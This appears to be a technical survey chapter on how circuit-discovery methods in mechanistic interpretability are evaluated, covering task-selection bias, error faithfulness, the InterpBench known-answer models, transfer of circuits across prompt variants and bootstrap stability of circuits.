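The population most people have in mind is all the tasks a language model can do. There is no agreed list of these tasks, because people group prompts into tasks without a fixed rule for where one task ends and the next begins. Suppose a method succeeds on factual recall and fails on IOI. Its success rate is 50% if factual recall counts as one task, but about 97% (34 out of 35) if each of the roughly 34 relations in CounterFact counts as a separate task.

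Rai and colleagues found that examples with the same task label can rely on different mechanisms, and they argue that a circuit's scope should be defined by a shared computation. But researchers would have to run a circuit-finding method to learn which examples share a computation, so the resulting list wouldn't be independent of the method they want to test.

Researchers pick one clearly defined behaviour at a time instead of trying to explain every prediction on passages drawn at random from ordinary text. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) notes that researchers have explained the behaviour of some small models on all their training inputs, but calls this intractable for language models. Another reason is that the circuit for a clearly defined behaviour is easier to interpret.

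### Workable substitutes

A researcher can choose a narrower population whose members are all listed. For example, she could draw ten of CounterFact's relations at random, and the sample would support a modest claim about the relations in CounterFact.

If the population is small enough, a researcher can test all of it. In *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, the blogger ronakrm did this for prompts within one task, indirect object identification (IOI), running GPT-2 small on all nine million or so sentences that fit the original IOI templates in which the repeated name comes first. The model preferred the wrong name in 1.348% of them. The failures clustered on particular names. When Lisa was the repeated name and Katie the right answer, the logit difference averaged 0.02, compared with 1.82 when Lisa appeared with other names. A small random sample could easily have missed this pair. The result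 has no sampling error, but it covers only the names, places and objects tested.

Another option is to choose properties that might affect the method, arrange them in a grid and put tasks in every cell. The five tasks of the imaginary researcher in the previous section would fill only half of this one:

| | Model nearly always right | Model often wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Information is in the prompt | IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement | (none) |
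| Information comes from training | Category of a thing, factual recall | (none) |

A full grid shows whether the method can work under each combination of properties, but not how often it works, because the cells may not be equally common in the population. Each cell needs at least two tasks, since a single failure could come from the cell's properties or from an oddity of the task. If a list of the population's tasks exists, the researcher can draw tasks at random within each cell (stratified sampling). Bean and colleagues recommend random or stratified sampling, and note that a small, well-designed dataset can be more valid than a large one.

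A researcher can also search for hard cases. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for prompts on which the published IOI and docstring circuits differ most from the full model. In both tasks the worst cases were far from the average, and some followed a pattern, such as the IOI circuit doing badly in romantic contexts. Such a search is an efficient way to refute a universal claim and find what to repair. It can't be used to estimate how common failures are, because it selects for them.

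### What each filter removes

Before a task reaches a published suite, it usually has to pass several filters, and each one narrows the claim.

If researchers select only tasks that the model does well, their claims apply only to such tasks. Different models do well on different tasks, so an apparent difference between two models may come from a difference in their task suites. If researchers also drop individual prompts that the model gets wrong, their claims no longer cover the model's mistakes.

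Requiring a one-token answer can exclude models as well as tasks. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) ran a subtraction task only on Llama-3.1 8B because Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 split numbers into separate digits.

The most damaging filter is to keep only tasks where the localisation comes out clean, because this selects tasks by the result the suite is supposed to measure. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this kind of selection in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They traced computations in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and obtained satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published success cases, which they call "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

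A milder version of this filter is to choose tasks that look easy to explain. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports circuits for three tasks "chosen for their apparent simplicity". Researchers interpreted the circuits by hand, which took about a day's work each. Sharkey and colleagues observe that researchers have generally chosen simple tasks on purpose, and that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well.

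### From 100 candidates to five

Suppose a researcher starts with a list of 100 candidate tasks and publishes results on five. The numbers are invented.

| Stage | Tasks remaining |
|---|---|
| Candidate list | 100 |
| The model answers correctly | 40 |
| The answer is one token | 20 |
| The method gives a clean localisation | 9 |
| The researcher writes the task up | 5 |

The paper reports five successes out of five. To find what this implies for the original list, let *N* be the number of candidates, *s* the known successes and *f* the known failures. In the worst case the method would fail on every untested task, and in the best case it would succeed on all of them, so

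$$\frac{s}{N} \;\le\; \text{success rate} \;\le\; \frac{N-f}{N}$$

A reader who sees only the paper knows of five successes and no failures, so the success rate on the 100 candidates could be anything from 5% to 100%.

If the researcher publishes the whole table, the reader learns that the method succeeded on nine tasks and failed on 11. The bounds on the success rate across all 100 tasks become 9% and 89%, which are still wide because she never ran the method on 80 of them. For the 40 tasks that the model can do, the bounds are 9/40 and 29/40, or about 23% and 73%. For the 20 that also have one-token answers, the success rate is exactly 9/20, or 45%, in the same experiment that can be reported as "five out of five."

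These bounds need no statistical assumptions, and publishing the counts takes almost no effort. The researcher could narrow the bounds by randomly sampling from the 20 tasks she excluded for their longer answers and scoring the method by the probability of the whole answer. If success has no clear meaning on the 60 tasks that the model can't do, she should remove them from the population and report that she did.

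### What testing only on correct answers hides

If a suite drops the prompts that a model gets wrong, it can't be used to test whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors, even if those errors are rare. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 100,000 IOI prompts, and it scored the wrong name higher in 884. They then tested whether circuits reproduce these errors, counting a circuit as agreeing with the model if it scored the same name higher, right or wrong. They calculated agreement separately for the model's correct answers and its errors.

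The circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand had a faithfulness of 0.956 when average values replaced the heads outside it. It agreed with 99.5% of the model's correct answers but only 15.2% of its errors. On the other 84.8% of errors, the circuit gave the right answer, because there were only two names to choose from. Three circuits found by automatic methods had the same weakness. Across all four circuits, agreement was 97.3–99.5% on correct answers and 11.4–41.7% on errors. An overall average would hide this weakness because the model rarely makes errors. The hand-found circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of all prompts.

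Circuits may reproduce errors less often than correct answers because the errors are close calls, which any small disturbance could reverse. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers that the model had preferred by equally small margins. On IOI, the hand-found circuit still agreed with 94.9% of those correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, though, close calls accounted for the gap. A circuit with 2% of the edges in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers, but with only 46.7% of the closely matched ones and 54.9% of the errors. The problem is common in these tests but not universal, and in the docstring task one automatically found circuit reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

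Zhang and colleagues recovered most of the missing errors by adding the outputs of further attention heads to the circuit at particular positions, 63 additions in all. On 26,000 new prompts, this raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached at best 41.3% agreement on errors. Some of the added heads carried information about the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with what the heads would have read from "snack", the circuit returned to the correct name in 107 of 137 recovered errors. The object, which is filler in the IOI templates, therefore helps determine when GPT-2 small fails.

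One could reasonably defend the original circuit by saying that it was meant to explain how the model finds the right name, and that errors have other causes. But this narrows the claim to correct answers on IOI, so someone diagnosing a mistake can't rely on the circuit. Including errors when searching for a circuit only partly solves this problem. When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the total weight in one automatic search, agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%.

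Their study also filters tasks, but in the opposite direction, excluding those on which the models make too few errors. It left out greater-than because GPT-2 small makes no errors on it, and two other tasks because the models made only seven errors on one and five on the other.

### Models built to contain a known circuit

All these tests compare a circuit with the model's output, because nobody knows which circuit the model uses. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, know of no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real-world transformers. Human analysis can substitute for proof, but it is fallible. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, re-examined an attention head in the model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had said attends to the previous token. On 150 samples of general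 text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, avoid the problem by training models to contain a circuit that the researchers have specified. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer.
2. Compile it into transformer weights with a tool called Tracr. This model has a known circuit, but most of its weights are zero, which makes it a poor stand-in for a trained one.
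3. Create a new transformer with spare attention heads, and assign each step of the program to one of its components.
4. Train the new transformer until it gives the right answers and uses only the assigned components to compute them.

The last step relies on patching. For example, a program might count the letter "a" in a string and report whether the count is above one. It would answer yes for "aab", where the count is 2, and no for "abb", where the count is 1. During training, the researchers run the transformer on "aab" but replace the counting head's output with its output from "abb". The program would answer no with that count, so the training penalises the transformer if it doesn't also answer no. When they instead replace the output of a head that has no assigned role, the answer should remain yes, and the training penalises any change. Gupta and colleagues found that without this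 second penalty, components outside the intended circuit still affected the output.

InterpBench has 86 models with known circuits, 85 based on programs and one on a simplified version of the IOI circuit. Researchers can therefore score a method by how well it separates the circuit's true edges from the others. ACDC goes through the edges one by one and removes those whose removal barely changes the output, while subnetwork probing learns which components to keep. On 16 of the models, ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing (*p* ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on a few tasks had found the two about equally good.

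Known-answer suites are also filtered. Tan and colleagues applied the same training to 30 further programs and kept the eight that passed a check on the result. The suite therefore represents programs that this procedure can implant, which may be the simpler ones. Tan and colleagues published both numbers, so the bounds above apply. A method that found the circuit in all eight would have a success rate between 27% and 100% on the original 30.

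### Whether a high score identifies the better circuit

Automatic methods use faithfulness scores to choose among possible circuits. If the wrong circuit scores highest, a more thorough search won't help. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the score on ten InterpBench tasks and four tasks that people had analysed in ordinary pretrained models: IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and acronym prediction.

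They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They first measured each circuit's faithfulness, defined here as the similarity between its output probabilities and the full model's, on one set of prompts. They then measured how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts or, for the greater-than task, a valid year. They counted a misranking whenever the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

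In the four pretrained tasks, faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs, depending on which method had produced the circuits. Choosing at random would misrank about half, so the score is informative but often wrong. The mistakes were usually small, with an average loss of one or two percentage points of agreement. These figures come from tests that filled the excluded edges with values from other prompts. When the researchers used zeros instead, faithfulness misranked 38–44% of pairs, and for one method the average loss was almost 12 points.

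The score also sometimes ranked another circuit above the known one. In the InterpBench tasks, this happened in 10.8% of comparisons for circuits found by ACDC and 0.3% for those found by EAP-IG, a gradient-based method. Some circuits outscored the known one despite reproducing much less of the model's behaviour.

The results for EAP-IG show that a high score proves little about mechanism. On average, its circuits gave the model's answer at least 99.7% of the time in each of the ten InterpBench tasks. The built-in circuits did so 97.3% to 100% of the time, and EAP-IG's circuits did better than them in nine tasks. A circuit that does better than the built-in one can't be identical to it. The agreement measure that Geng and colleagues use to compare circuits therefore tests only one requirement of a correct explanation, and a circuit with the wrong edges can meet it.

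They attribute the misrankings to the replaced values, which give the remaining components inputs they would never receive in normal operation. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original values outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score, on new prompts as well. They tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the experiment shows that altered inputs can cause a misranking but is weaker evidence that such inputs are the main cause.

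### Whether built models resemble trained ones

One objection to known-answer tasks is that a model trained to contain a chosen circuit may be unlike one that learned its own. Ordinary training avoids this problem but leaves the circuit unknown.

Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their built models are realistic. In the example they plot, the weights have a distribution close to that of an ordinarily trained model, and ACDC's behavior on the ordinary model is closer to its behavior on their model than to its behavior on a compiled Tracr model. But their models are very small and each runs a single algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same weights for many tasks. Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness misranked 18.0% of pairs in the pretrained tasks and 8.7% in InterpBench, using values from other prompts in both. The two groups differ in their tasks as well as their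 training, so the gap may not be due to training alone, but it suggests that built models can make a score look more reliable than it is.

InterpBench may not be the worst-case test that Gupta and colleagues say it is. They argue that a method that can't find the circuit in such simple models won't give faithful results in large ones. But the gradients in their models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfect scores, and they suggest this as a reason why some gradient-based methods did badly. A method could fail on InterpBench for this reason and still work on an ordinary model. Whether the benchmark's stated circuit is complete also depends on the type of test. Components outside the circuit had no effect when the researchers replaced their outputs with averages, but some did when the researchers used zeros instead.

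It therefore makes sense to combine known-answer tasks with tasks in pretrained models, as Geng and colleagues did. A method that does well on both has passed one test with a reliable answer key and another on a realistic model.

### Famous tasks and memorised circuits

Reusing famous tasks makes results comparable, but it has a drawback when language models do the research. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025. The agent receives the components of a circuit, designs its own experiments and explains what each component does. They compared its explanations with six published circuit analyses, and the agent appeared competitive with the human experts.

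They then asked Claude to describe the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments. It listed the heads by layer and number and described their roles. Its answer included all 16 heads in five of the published circuit's seven groups, but it wrongly added two heads to one group. GPT-5, which judged the agent's explanations, also showed signs of recalling the circuit.

Such recall is easy to miss. Claude didn't mention during the analysis that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, and its results were imperfect even though it knew the published answer. To test how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with increasing amounts of scrambled data. Accuracy changed little at first but fell substantially once scrambled data exceeded 70% of the mixture. Memory alone therefore can't explain Claude's performance,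 though it may have helped at lower noise levels. For a less famous circuit that tracks which object is in which box, Claude could guess an algorithm close to the published one without doing any experiments.

Other tests of research agents have the same weakness. The replication tasks in *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) include IOI, greater-than, docstring completion and acronyms, all of which have published solutions. Known-answer models can avoid this problem. InterpBench assigns the heads in a program to randomly chosen heads in the same layer of the model it trains, so a researcher can train another model with a different assignment and keep the answer private until the agent has finished.

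## Rewording the same task

A suite represents each task by a few templates, but the published claim is usually about the whole task. Researchers who find a circuit on the standard indirect object identification (IOI) templates will call it the IOI circuit, although the same task could appear in many other sentences. Putting new names in the same templates hardly tests whether the circuit handles the whole task, so researchers also try it on variants of the prompts that follow the same rule.

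### Moving a circuit between variants

Rai and colleagues tested whether circuits transfer between variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition, and sequence completion. In entity binding, the prompt says which object is in which box, then asks about one box. If a coin is in box F and a cup is in box K, the model should complete "Box F contains the" with "coin". In sequence completion, a list of names repeats and stops early, and the model has to supply the next name.

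There were 32 variants: 7 of IOI, 17 of entity binding, 5 of arithmetic and 3 of sequence completion. Some change the complexity, for instance by putting three people in the sentence instead of two. Others change the syntax, for instance by changing which of eight boxes the question is about, or the domain, for instance by using "Person X" and "Person Y" in place of names. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and each was used only for the tasks it could do reasonably well.

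Rai and colleagues compared two variants only if they differed in one respect. They found a circuit for each with EAP-IG, keeping 5% of the model's edges, and tested it on the other variant's prompts. The shortfall of variant *i*'s circuit on variant *j* is

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j)$$

where *f* is faithfulness, *C* a circuit and *D* a set of test prompts. Both terms use variant *j*'s prompts, so the comparison is with the circuit that the same method finds for that variant.

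A small shortfall could be due to chance, so they estimated a noise floor for each variant. They drew two random resamples of its 200 test prompts, with repeats allowed, and measured the difference in the circuit's faithfulness between them. They did this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. A transfer counted as a failure if the shortfall was larger than both variants' floors. The median floor was 5.6 percentage points. They excluded one pair because its floor was about 122 points, too high for any shortfall to exceed, which left 136 pairs.

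| Task | Models | Pairs | Both circuits transfer | One transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 2 | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest failures occurred in Qwen, where a circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on the eighth-box questions. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) The eighth-box circuit did not fail on questions about the first box, where it scored 1.22.

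### How much the failures prove

The overall success rate depends heavily on which tasks had the most variants. Both circuits transferred in 43 of 136 pairs, or 32%, but 101 of the 136 pairs came from entity binding. If each task counts equally, the rate is about 50%, and the rates for individual tasks range from 14% for IOI to 100% for sequence completion. The 32% is therefore weak evidence about rewording beyond this collection of variants.

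A transfer can also count as failed after a very small loss. In arithmetic the floors were only 1.3 to 3.1 points, so a loss of about 3 points could be enough, and no arithmetic circuit scored below 0.90 on another variant. The test counts only shortfalls, so a circuit can pass with a score that is far too high. Qwen's circuit for eight boxes passed with a score of 1.98 on prompts with two boxes, although a circuit that scores nearly double the model is not reproducing the model's behaviour.

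Rai and colleagues suggest that in a one-way failure, one variant's mechanism may include the other's, or the two may be distinct and partly overlap. The search may also have found a poor circuit for one of the variants. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on IOI sentences that name the giver first scored 0.85 on passive sentences, while the circuit found on passive sentences scored only 0.52 on them. The passive circuit is evidently not the best one of its size for passive sentences, so its failure elsewhere is weak evidence about how the model works.

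The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are better evidence of different mechanisms. Three came from replacing names with letters in IOI, one in each model. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names fell 27.0 points short on letters, and the circuit for letters fell 12.7 points short on names. A fourth pair came from two harder versions of IOI in Llama, and the other three involved questions about the eighth box. Some of the failures across the seven pairs were marginal, including one of 5.9 points against a floor of 5.3.

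The noise floor also leaves out variation in the circuit itself, which would change with a new draw of prompts, as would its score. Circuits found on two halves of one variant's prompts had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.58. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, so overlap alone doesn't reliably predict whether a circuit will transfer.

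### One faithful circuit for two tasks

A common response to template dependence is to pool several templates and find one circuit for all of them. Even if that circuit is faithful, the model may not have a single mechanism for the task. Rai and colleagues showed this by pooling prompts from two tasks that nobody would expect to share a mechanism.

In Llama, a circuit found on addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit found on entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. The same search, run on equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, found a circuit with the same number of edges as before. This pooled circuit scored 0.92 on addition, matching the addition circuit, and 0.70 on entity binding, compared with 0.60 for the entity-binding circuit. It was largely a combination of the two separate circuits, with 28% of its edges appearing in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only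 in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither.

The mixture need not be balanced. In GPT-2 small, a pooled circuit reached 88% of the IOI circuit's faithfulness on IOI when only 30% of the prompts were IOI and the rest were sequence completion. With EAP-IG, all ten combinations of task pair and model gave a circuit that scored at least 0.46 on both tasks. The older method EAP showed the pattern in seven of nine combinations. On addition and entity binding in Llama, its pooled circuit scored 0.71 and 0.08, so it effectively covered only addition. A high score on pooled templates can therefore come from one mechanism or several, and one has to test the templates separately to find out which.

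### Templates with almost separate circuits

Circuits can differ even more within a single task. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that test subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from 15 sentence patterns, each with a singular and a plural version. The verb has to agree with the first noun in a pattern such as "The pilot from the villages", and with the second in "The pilots that the guard". The patterns formed two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

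Wu and colleagues also found template-dependent circuits for IOI and in a second model, Pythia-160M. They argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because the task can appear in an unlimited number of templates. If so, adjusting a circuit to control a model might not work on an untested template. In their example, patching a circuit found on a different prompt to encourage plural verbs made singular verbs more likely.

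The argument has a gap because an unlimited number of templates doesn't require an unlimited number of circuits. The agreement templates formed only two groups, and if every new template fell into one of them, two circuits would cover the task. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way yet to predict which templates will share a circuit. Until there is one, nobody can know that a list of groups is complete, but a complete list may still exist.

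Low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ, either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found two subgraphs of GPT-2 that both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every IOI prompt. The subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. However, the search included a penalty that pushed the second subgraph away from the first. Wu and colleagues used no such penalty, and their circuits still separated by template. That separation probably reflects a real difference in how GPT-2 small processes the sentences, but moving circuits between the two groups, as Rai and colleagues did, would test this more directly than counting shared edges.

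Wu and colleagues tested whether a model with fewer connections would have to use a single circuit for all templates of a task. They used transformers that OpenAI researchers had trained to have mostly zero weights, and two tasks about Python code. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount in the comparison they plot. The extra overlap may mean only that the sparser models had fewer parts for any circuit to use.

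### Circuits for prompts and groups of prompts

If a single task name covers several mechanisms, researchers can instead start with circuits for single prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, a method that traces a circuit from one run of the model, without a corrupted prompt. For each attention head, it identifies the earlier components that caused the head to attend to a particular word, then traces those components back in the same way.

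They applied it to IOI prompts in 15 wordings and two name orders. In ABBA order, the recipient comes first ("Mary and John ... John gave a drink to"), and in BABA order, the giver comes first ("John and Mary ... John gave a drink to"). They grouped the resulting circuits by similarity. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by name order, with no clear effect of wording. Pythia-160M's circuits formed a larger number of small groups that followed the wording. A suite that varied only wording or only name order would have made one of the models look much more consistent than it is.

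The transfer results of Rai and colleagues partly support the split in GPT-2 small. The ABBA circuit scored 0.52 on BABA prompts, where BABA's own circuit scored 0.85. The gap was small on ABBA prompts, where the BABA circuit scored 0.55 and ABBA's own circuit scored 0.59.

ACC++ also suggests what differs between the two name orders. In both, GPT-2 small uses the same head in layer 9 to copy the right name to the output, but the head receives different information, which a list of important heads would not show. For BABA prompts, earlier heads mark the recipient as the second item in a pair. In ABBA prompts, the recipient is the first name, and the head relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions from text examples that activate each signal, and Franco and colleagues treat them as suggestive.

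A circuit for one prompt is of little use for predicting the next prompt. Franco and colleagues therefore represent each group by the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others. Rai and colleagues instead group the prompts first, by which edges matter most for each, and then find one circuit per group. In the seven pairs of variants where neither circuit transferred, this method put 100% of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by a single variant, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

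Testing the groups' circuits gave a weaker result. Only four of the seven pairs showed a clear division, with different circuits explaining different variants, and random groups showed a division in two of the pairs. For the other 129 pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random one. Rai and colleagues had also told the method how many groups to make. The method is a reasonable way to generate hypotheses about where a task divides, but each hypothesis then needs a transfer test. How to assign a new prompt to a group is still an open problem, so the scope of each circuit remains unclear.

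### Keeping only the stable edges

One could also keep a single circuit and remove the parts that depend on the choice of prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this by deleting prompts at random, running a circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeating the process 1,000 times. An edge stays in the circuit only if the method selects it in nearly all of the runs. They prove that, with 99.9% confidence, the decision to keep an edge would be the same for any dataset within *r* changes of the original, where

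$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

Here *p*<sub>del</sub> is the probability of deleting each prompt and τ is the required level of agreement. If *p*<sub>del</sub> is 0.6 and τ is 0.95, then *r* is 1, so the guarantee covers adding, removing or replacing one prompt. Raising *p*<sub>del</sub> to 0.99 increases *r* to 59, but each run then uses only about 1% of the prompts. The replacement prompts can have any wording, so the guarantee covers rewording up to *r* prompts in a large dataset, but not rewriting the whole dataset in a new template.

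The evidence for new kinds of prompt is experimental. Anani and colleagues compared stable circuits with ordinary EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small, using prompts from a shifted distribution. The difference in accuracy was clearest on IOI-Hard, a more difficult version of IOI, where the stable circuit answered 91% of the shifted prompts correctly and the ordinary one 85%. On ordinary IOI and greater-than, both kinds of circuit scored at least 99%, but the stable ones needed 40% fewer edges on IOI and 80% fewer on greater-than. These results may favor the stable circuits, because Anani and colleagues tuned the stability settings for each task and reported the best configuration.

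The full model answered only 79% of the shifted IOI-Hard prompts correctly. The stable circuit got 91% right, so its answers must differ from the model's on at least 12% of the prompts, compared with at least 6% for the ordinary circuit. The stable circuit is better at the task, which is useful for extracting a small network that performs it. But it may be a worse explanation of GPT-2 small, because it omits whatever causes some of the model's mistakes. Testing this would require checking whether the circuit and the model give the same answers, which accuracy on reworded prompts doesn't measure.

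### GPT-2 small's conflicting IOI scores

Any statement about a model's mechanism for IOI assumes that the model can do the task, but published accuracies for GPT-2 small range from 13% to over 99%. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports the lowest accuracies and concludes that the model does not solve the task.

| Source | Prompts | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
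|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 100,000 from 15 templates | Right name ranks above the other name | 99.3% |
| Rai and colleagues | 500 for each name order | Probably the same | 98.8% (ABBA), 99.6% (BABA) |
| *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* | 300 from 4 templates | First word the model writes is the right name | 79.7% |
| Xu | One template, both name orders | Right name ranks above the other name | 57% |
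| Xu | Same as above | Right name ranks above every other token | 13% |

Rai and colleagues' results on entity binding suggest that their scoring rule compared the right answer only with the alternatives in the prompt. GPT-2 small scored 50.4% with two objects to choose from, 37.4% with three and 22.6% with five, which is close to guessing among the objects listed.

A stricter rule explains part of the 79.7% accuracy, but the object "the keys" explains more of it. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* used eight objects, including "a drink", "a book" and "the keys". GPT-2 small failed 42 of the 45 prompts about keys and only 19 of the other 255. Without the keys prompts, its accuracy would have been 92.5%. Across five random draws of the prompts, the failure rate for keys stayed between 75% and 93%. The object is irrelevant to the rule, but it changes the score more than most deliberate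 variations do.

The low figures in Xu's test more likely reflect something in its setup than GPT-2 small's ability. Xu's 57% is barely better than guessing between two names, but two other groups found near-perfect performance on very similar sentences. Scoring can't explain the difference, because Wang and colleagues used the same rule and got 99.3%. Xu's template, "When [name] and [name] went to the [place], [name] gave a [object] to", isn't unusual either. One possible cause is that Xu selected words that are single tokens in the three larger models the study examines, and some of them may split into several tokens in GPT-2.

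### A procedure for testing variants

None of these studies establishes how many variants are enough, but their results suggest how to design a test.

1. **State the rule before writing variants.** In standard IOI, the right answer is both the person who isn't giving and the name that occurs only once. Rai and colleagues' "filler" variant adds "Mary was talking on the phone", so both names occur twice and only the first rule still works. In their passive variant ("John was given drink by"), Mary is the giver and only the second rule works. GPT-2 small scored 68.4% on the filler variant and 94.8% on the passive. Whether each one is a variant of the task or a different task depends on which rule the researcher had in mind.

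2. **Change one feature at a time.** For most tasks the list should include the order of the names or facts, the position of the answer, the sentence wording, the number of candidates and the type of label. It should also include the words in slots that are supposed not to matter, with a separate score for each word.

3. **Include the extremes of any feature that has a range.** In Llama, the circuit for the first box scored 0.96 on questions about the second, close to the 1.00 of that variant's own circuit. On the eighth box it scored 0.52 against 0.91. A researcher who tried only neighbouring positions would have missed the failure.

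4. **Choose the number of variants by the failure rate that the test should detect.** If a share *q* of all rewordings breaks the result, then *n* rewordings drawn at random will all miss the problem with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. When one rewording in five breaks it, five variants miss it 33% of the time and 14 miss it 4% of the time. When one in ten does, it takes 29 variants to bring the risk below 5%. Variants that the researcher picks by hand don't justify this calculation, though they can still reveal a failure.

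5. **Report the model's accuracy on every variant under two rules.** One is whether the right answer ranks above the listed alternatives, and the other is whether it ranks above every token. The prompts and their tokenisation should be public, so that others can trace a disagreement like the one over IOI.

6. **Find a circuit on each variant and test it on all the others.** The report should give the full grid of scores, including those above 1, with the noise floor for each variant and the size of each shortfall. A count of failures is not enough, because it treats a loss of 3 points like a loss of 66. If there is also a pooled circuit, its score on each variant belongs in the grid.

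7. **Name the variants in the claim.** For example, Rai and colleagues' data support the statement that a circuit with 5% of GPT-2 small's edges, found on two-person IOI sentences with names, scores 0.73 on such sentences and 0.56 when letters replace the names, where a circuit found on letters scores 0.83.

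## Drawing new prompts and changing the method's settings

When a circuit changes with the wording, the model may be processing the sentences differently. But a circuit can also change when the task and wording stay the same, if the researcher draws another thousand prompts from the same templates or averages the edge scores differently. In that case, the published circuit partly reflects the choice of prompts or averaging method.

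### Redrawing a dataset from itself

The bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on the particular sample, without collecting new data. It draws *n* prompts at random with replacement from a dataset of *n* prompts, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. The probability that a resample misses a given prompt is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, or about 37% when *n* is large. Repeating the draw gives many datasets that should differ roughly as fresh samples would.

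In circuit discovery, one reruns the whole search on each resample and calculates the Jaccard overlap for every pair of circuits. With 100 resamples there are 4,950 pairs. If two circuits of equal size share a fraction *s* of their edges, their overlap is

$$J = \frac{s}{2 - s}$$

so an overlap of 0.80 means that they share about 89% of their edges, and 0.56 means about 72%.

Small changes in the data can alter a circuit because the search averages each edge's score over the prompts and keeps only the edges above a cut-off. As an invented example, suppose the cut-off is 0.050 and two edges have true average scores of 0.051 and 0.049, each estimated with a standard error of 0.005. Across resamples, the search would keep the stronger edge about 58% of the time and the weaker one about 42%. If many edges lie this close to the cut-off, the circuit will change from one resample to the next even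 though the edges hardly differ in importance.

### How stable the standard circuits are

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, applied the bootstrap to circuits for IOI, subject–verb agreement and greater-than. They used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B, with 100 resamples. They also tried new datasets from prompt generators and paraphrased prompts. Their appendix gives the mean overlap for eight of the nine combinations of task and model:

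| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than | Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI | Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | (not run) |
| Agreement | Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | (not run) |
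| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | (not run) |
| Published mean | | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |
| Mean of the first five rows | | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The published mean overlaps for the bootstrap and paraphrase do not cover the same tasks. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement prompts, which they considered too simple, and agreement had some of the highest bootstrap overlaps. On the five combinations with both figures, the mean is 0.43 for the bootstrap and 0.80 for paraphrase, a wider gap than between the published means.

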